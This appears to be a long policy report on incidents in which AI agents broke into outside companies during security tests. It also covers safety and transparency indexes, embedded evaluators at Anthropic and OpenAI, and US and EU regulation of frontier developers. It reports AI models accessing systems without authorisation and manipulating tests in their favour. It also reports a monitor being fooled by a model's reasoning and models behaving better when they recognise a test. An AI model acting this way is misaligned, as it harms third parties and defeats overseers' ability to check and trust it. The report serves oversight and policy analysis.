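Anthropic found its fourth case while gathering transcripts to give to METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad. However, this meant relying on one Claude model to judge others. In a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems missed the most worrying of the known incidents because the monitor accepted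 the model's own reasoning that nothing was real.

METR has agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The four don't include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given the model internet access.

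### Meta and Google

Google's case is the closest comparison with Anthropic's, because both involved the same contractor and the same kind of mistake. In late July, Irregular told Google about three break-ins, around the time Anthropic was preparing its announcement. Anthropic published within days, while Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story about seven weeks later, according to *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026). Google then confirmed the newspaper's account, as *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) also notes.

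Google said it had changed its testing procedures, the affected companies had been told and no damage was done. It didn't name the companies or say which Gemini model was involved. It may have thought that telling the victims was enough, and companies don't usually announce every security problem. But Anthropic warned the public without identifying its victims, and if Google had done the same, other developers could have checked their tests sooner.

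Google also said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real. This may be true, but Anthropic found a similar observation about its own model much less reassuring after doing the reruns. Without the transcripts or an independent investigation, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini would usually stop.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its AI models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The Information had reported the incident first, and Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). NPR's Huo Jingnan called the company's initial statement "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*). In a letter about the incident, the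 Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests like these.

The disclosures seem to have led to further disclosures. OpenAI's announcement directly prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic publicly urged other developers to search too. This is some support for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, although journalists had to reveal what had happened at Meta and Google.

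### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Index combines evidence on disclosure and many other safety practices. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected the evidence, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply.

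Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer could decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the grades into numbers, with 4 for an A and 2 for a C, and averaged them across reviewers, then across domains.

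| Company | Score | Grade | Change since the winter 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | None |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D, and from sixth place to fourth |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D− | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Down from D, and from fourth place to seventh |
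| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Down from D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded before |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the text of the Index gives it a C+ in one place. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points. With so few reviewers, gaps of a few hundredths of a point mean very little, but the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

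The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. A developer that discloses little about its good practices will therefore score badly. The institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also can't verify most of what companies say, so a developer with an excellent written policy can score well until somebody discovers that it ignores the policy.

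Anthropic still leads when the information-sharing domain, where it got its best grade, is left out. The other five letter grades average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, so the first four keep their order. This is only a partial check, because reviewers relied heavily on published evidence in the other domains too.

The institute's own views also affect the scoring. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could therefore lose marks for opposing the ban, however much it disclosed.

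According to Axios, Mistral objected that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That objection is reasonable for indicators that measure a developer's control over its models after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral publishes so little about dangerous capabilities, which it could test for before releasing the weights.

The reviewers' evidence also ends seven weeks before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the grades can't reflect how openly any of the four companies dealt with the incidents it disclosed that summer.

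Researchers at Stanford and other universities run a narrower comparison, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models and the effects of using them. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies fell by 17 points to 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, though the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives 40. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies had become more secretive.

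Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) ranked IBM first, with a score of 95. IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it probably has fewer secrets to protect from rivals. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their own models, but the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba themselves. Anthropic is therefore not the most cooperative company in every comparison. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

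### What employees can reveal

Employees can point out problems that their company has left out of its reports. But departing employees usually have to keep test results and internal documents confidential, so outsiders can learn from a warning like Coxon's how worried a well-informed person is without being able to check the reasons.

Anonymous claims are even harder to assess. The newsletter attacksurfaceai cited media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and quoted an unnamed insider who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's technical report supports part of this, as it describes unauthorised behaviour from May onwards and training that sometimes rewarded it. But it doesn't establish who warned the company's leaders about the training, or how they responded.

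On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

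Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other staff. Outsiders can't judge what happened without seeing the rule and the messages. OpenAI could reduce the damage, and make METR's work at the company easier to trust, by publishing what its employees may tell outside evaluators without asking first.

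Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies by June, according to the Future of Life Institute. The better policies covered AI-specific concerns, such as breaches of a safety framework, and let staff report anonymously, but even these set few standards for investigating complaints. The reviewers also found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

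SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people these staff may tell. The law may also not protect an engineer who works on something else and notices a danger.

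### Why an honest company can look worse

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many happen, how many it finds and how many of those it publishes. Suppose one developer has four incidents, and finds and publishes them all. A second has twelve, finds four and publishes one. The first would appear to have four times as many incidents as the second, although it had only a third as many.

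It would help if companies also reported how many runs they had reviewed. In July Anthropic disclosed six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The reports about Meta and Google contain no comparable figure. Rates can also mislead, because a company that tests stronger models on harder tasks, with fewer safeguards, should expect more incidents per run. The comparison would be fairer if the same outside testers ran the same tests on every company's models and published all the results.

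Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. Axios reported that in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI's agents had done real harm, so the states had reason to investigate beyond the disclosure itself. Still, if every detail a company publishes becomes evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to publish less. Regulators could reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and increase them for incidents it conceals. American aviation authorities already waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

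A publication deadline would put more pressure on companies that disclose little. Google would have missed a 30-day limit, while OpenAI's first announcement and Anthropic's first three cases would have met it easily. However, if the 30 days began only when a company learned of an incident, the safest legal strategy would be not to look for incidents. The rule would work only if companies also had to search their test records regularly.

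## Which developers let outsiders inspect them, and with what powers?

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic gives its main evaluator wider access, while OpenAI has brought in more organisations to do narrower jobs. Google and Meta have briefly opened some of their internal systems, and xAI and Microsoft have mostly offered support in principle. None of the evaluators can stop a training run or a release.

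### From short tests to continuing access

Outside testing started with models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. The private testers tried o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, first as early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and then in nearly final form.

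METR had relatively little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and warned that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why more time with the finished model would not solve the problem. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final version,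 so a test of that version could not have caught it.

Evaluators gradually got to see more. In October 2025, METR reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

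METR staff began an 11-week assessment inside Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry. His plan therefore partly extended something Anthropic was already trying.

### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator with ordinary access can test whether a model breaks rules when it thinks nobody will notice only by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This works for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour. In July, Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one of every 23,500 test runs. At that rate, and if each run is independent, an evaluator has about a 4% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 1,000 runs, but a nearly 99% chance if they can search 100,000 of the company's own transcripts.

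Researchers with access to a model's internals can study the calculations behind its answers. They may find signs that the model has recognised a test even if it doesn't mention this in its written reasoning. But they can misread those signs, so this evidence is most useful when it matches the model's behaviour.

Checkpoints and training records can show when a behaviour first appeared and whether the developer accidentally rewarded it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Someone testing only the finished model might have seen that behaviour but would have had to guess the cause.

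Internal records also show what the company knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public version sounded more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not false.

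Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because they can't request a document they don't know exists. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Inspection can change what a company does. In October 2026, an outside review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company changed its practice.

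### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The main terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Right to publish | Pay | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to an employee's | Ongoing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | None for its August to October assessment, apart from free use of models | None |
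| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information | Unclear | None |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two planned assessments | Its own findings, subject to redactions and possible delays | None for its Hugging Face investigation, apart from free use of models | None |
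| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Its own report, but nothing about internal-only models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses | Unclear | None |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

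Even limited redactions can remove a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on work that began in August, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

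OpenAI's arrangements don't yet match what Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

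The restrictions on talking to employees are a more serious weakness. NPR reported that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't report something managers are hiding without the company knowing. Few are likely to try so soon after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR. Von Arx also noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

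Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let Apollo disclose any refusal to confirm something and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

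OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, and Transluce plans a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

OpenAI's plan has some advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the large training run it is studying, where problems like those behind the Hugging Face incident might appear. Having several evaluators also makes the public less dependent on one organisation's judgement.

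Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to the committee. The foundation can veto releases, so it could act on Transluce's evidence. But the committee doesn't have to follow Transluce's advice, and the public won't see any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### What the other developers accept

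In METR's spring pilot, Google and Meta let outsiders study models that were not on sale, which is more access than many companies have given. But the pilot covered one month, and neither company's safety framework guarantees an outside review. The reporting on embedded evaluators up to early December does not describe either company giving outsiders continuing access like METR's at Anthropic.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed public support for embedding evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Support from Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella could make it easier for evaluators to ask for access, but it doesn't give them any. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or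 evaluators.

Government institutes are the other main inspectors. The UK set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The US institute, now called CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025. Under voluntary arrangements like these, the developer has a large say in which version the testers get and for how long.

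A government tester has some advantages over a nonprofit. It can consult weapons experts and use classified information that a private evaluator may not be allowed to see. It also doesn't need donations or a developer's goodwill to pay its staff. If it finds something alarming, it can take the evidence to officials with legal powers.

The US government showed in June that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models, which no embedded evaluator could have done. But a testing institute doesn't automatically have its government's powers. CAISI and AISI can examine open-weight models without asking the developer, but only after release.

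### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic later compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations such examiners at the largest national banks, where they review records and question staff throughout the year.

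The comparison works well for the daily job. Someone who is always in the building learns how the company operates and can notice changes between formal reviews. The company also finds it harder to tidy up before an inspection. A constant presence matters even more in AI, because a model can change greatly in a few months of training.

But bank examiners have much more power than METR. The law lets an examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner's agency can order the bank to stop unsafe practices, impose fines and remove executives. METR can ask questions, draw conclusions and publish them, but Anthropic could end the arrangement.

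Bank examiners are also public employees who report to their agency. The Comptroller's office is funded mostly by fees from the banks, but an inspector can still be independent if the companies it inspects must pay and can't take their money to a friendlier one. METR relies on donations and takes its instructions from its own managers, and no banking-style law requires it to report a serious danger to the government.

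AI evaluators can say more in public than bank examiners can. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, while bank examination reports are generally confidential to avoid frightening depositors and revealing customers' business.

Bank examiners can fail even when they have both access to a bank and the power to make it change. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings against it. Their access had let them find many of the bank's problems, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems in time. An embedded evaluator without such powers depends on the company or a government to act.

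Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the banking comparison is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But Amodei's essay also called for agreements between companies and governments, so he was not offering METR as the only check. His critics have a better case when they question METR's independence and staffing.

### Independence

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Such ties can make evaluators too lenient even if nobody pays them to be. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

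These ties would be hard to avoid completely. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many learned how at the companies. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August, bringing knowledge that an outsider would need years to acquire. Evaluators can reduce the conflict by keeping people away from their former employers for a time. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they oversaw, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols.

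METR has twice been willing to embarrass Anthropic, which gives some reason to trust it. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February Risk Report, and Anthropic planned changes to the report. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might already have crossed its automated research threshold. But METR has agreed with Anthropic that the current catastrophic risk is low, so nobody knows how either organisation would behave if METR concluded that the company should stop.

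METR and Transluce took no payment for the work, so money is a smaller concern with them than with some other evaluators, although free computing still gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter goes beyond pay and asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they inspect.

Accenture seems to fail that test. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, and it may know a lot about how businesses use AI, but it would still be a poor choice as the only judge of whether Claude is safe.

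Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises similar doubts. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The arrangement is closer to hiring a specialist than to accepting an inspector, though the work could be very useful.

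### Can a few evaluators keep up?

METR's assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews, and Anthropic was changing its models and methods during the assessment.

METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This is a lot for a nonprofit, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every 32 hours, on average. METR also has to divide its staff among several companies.

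Evaluators don't need to match a company's spending, because checking one claim is usually much cheaper than developing a model. Apollo's plan takes advantage of this. Over four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, it will examine four areas:

- whether training encourages models to undermine human control
- whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour
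- whether it has happened during internal use
- whether the models' reasoning would give it away

If OpenAI claims that no model has tried this during internal use, one convincing counterexample would disprove it. Finding none is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how many records Apollo can search and how well.

AI can help with the search, and METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models to analyse data. But an evaluator that uses Claude to investigate Claude may miss things that the model overlooks or conceals. Using several developers' models would reduce this risk, if the company being inspected let those models access its data.

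Outside testers can also make dangerous mistakes. Pattern Labs, one of the outside testers of o3, later became Irregular. A misconfigured Irregular test environment was involved in the break-ins by three companies' models. As evaluators get better access, they have a greater need for security as good as the developer's.

### Secrets and evidence

An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. OpenAI reduces the danger by making embedded staff work on OpenAI devices at OpenAI offices.

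Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A full description of how a model got past a safeguard might help criminals, and details of a better training method would help competitors go faster. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that the company's safety argument is weak.

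Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are too quick to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Financial auditors check standard accounts against established rules, but the science of evaluating AI is young. Evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that the model has learned to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can argue about what it means and develop standards.

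METR's November assessment supports this concern. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can't offer a better interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. Publishing everything could speed up the race, but Anthropic could let a second independent group examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish any disagreement.

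### Who chooses the inspector?

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators. The hope of future invitations can influence an evaluator even if the company makes no threat, as METR's worries over its Hugging Face report showed.

A company that picks a lenient inspector arguably gains little, because informed critics won't trust the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both picked METR, whose researchers have publicly contradicted them. METR's reputation for independence is valuable to the companies, which gives them a reason to tolerate bad reviews. But the general public can't easily tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, and a developer under pressure may care more about its next release than about what specialists think.

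Using several evaluators helps, particularly if each can publish its disagreements with the others. A company could also appoint evaluators for a fixed term that it can't end early, or let an independent body choose them. These steps would remove much of the company's power to punish criticism, even without a law making inspection compulsory. They would not let an evaluator halt a release, but a company could grant that power by contract too.

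## How do these differences shape law and politics?

Contracted evaluators can inspect only the companies that invite them, while a law can cover every developer. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had adopted rules for frontier developers, but Congress had not. The companies have signed some of these measures, fought others and spent money on elections whose winners will decide the next ones. These choices are easier to check than a general statement in favour of regulation.

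### Who signed the European code

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

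Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

| Company | European code | State laws in California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Endorsed California's before it passed, criticised an early version of New York's, then supported the final one |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Did not endorse California's before it passed, but now wants it strengthened; supported New York's final version |
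| Google | Signed in full, with objections | Endorsed neither, while trade groups it belongs to opposed California's |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Took no prominent part |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Took no prominent part |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Took no prominent part |
| Meta | Refused | Called California's a step in the right direction, but funds campaigns against strict state rules |

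Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company is careful. Mistral signed the whole code and xAI signed its safety chapter, yet both got an F in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, while Meta refused to sign and got a D+. Companies that sign can, however, be questioned about whether they have kept their commitments. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion.

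### What California and New York require

California's first attempt, a bill called SB 1047, would have required safety precautions before training and made it easier to sue a negligent developer. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

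SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

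The law has two weaknesses. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may not count. Google therefore did not necessarily violate the law by staying publicly silent about the Gemini break-ins for seven weeks. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

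New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

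Anthropic has mostly supported these laws. It endorsed SB 53 while the bill was before the legislature, but in June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that RAISE was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. He argues that transparency was the right aim while the dangers were uncertain, because detailed rules might have missed the real ones.

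OpenAI has shifted its position further. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. A year later, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Fortune (2026) noted that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI from competitors. In September the company announced support for more state legislation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

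These laws are easier to support now that companies have done much of the required work. OpenAI published a single governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit both SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI (2026) says the document applies the relevant parts of its existing Preparedness Framework and that some of the company's internal practices already went beyond the law.

### Should federal law override the states?

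Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Companies have a reasonable argument for it, since fifty different definitions of an incident would create a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer. But Congress can also use preemption to remove state rules without setting federal ones in their place.

A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, though Congress had no federal safety law ready to replace state laws. Amodei publicly opposed it, arguing that a decade was far too long for a technology moving this fast, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

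The White House's 2026 policy framework asks Congress to override state AI laws and would create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. In June, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act set off another argument over preempting state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

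OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about how to divide authority between the states and the federal government than about what the rules should contain. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the best of them nationally. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, counts California, New York and Illinois as the first steps. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal law, once in place, replace state laws on the same frontier risks and leave the states in charge of matters such as child protection and electricity.

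Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. By November Amodei had gone further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas.

That difference matters a great deal if the federal law is weak. If Congress copied the gap in California's definition of an incident, California could still close the gap in its own law under a floor, but would have to wait for Congress under OpenAI's plan. The drawback of a floor is that a developer with customers in every state would in practice have to follow the strictest state's law, and that state's voters might not have considered the effect on everyone else.

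Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Senate Democrats say AI legislation will be a top priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Democrats pass. The article also cites Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. If Congress can't override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses, state laws will probably remain the main American rules for frontier developers until at least 2029.

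### Money in the midterm elections

Leading the Future, the largest of the AI industry's political funds, is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports one national policy instead of separate state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

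By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own funds for state elections, where small sums can have a large effect. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal ones. Leading the Future and Meta's funds had together raised more than nine times as much as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action was also raising money from others. These figures date from early in the election year, so they don't show what either side finally spent.

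Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI supported the final version of that law. Brockman's donations are personal and don't commit OpenAI, but he is its president, signed the White House accord on its behalf, and in November co-wrote its appeal for shared limits on superintelligence. Legislators deciding how seriously to take OpenAI's support for regulation have good reason to consider both the company's statements and its president's donations.

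Anthropic's spending also serves its interests, since it funds efforts to elect people who are likely to favour the company's proposals. Amodei wrote in June that the company intended to give those proposals "substantial financial backing". The risk that money will distort the law is the same whether a donor wants more regulation or less.

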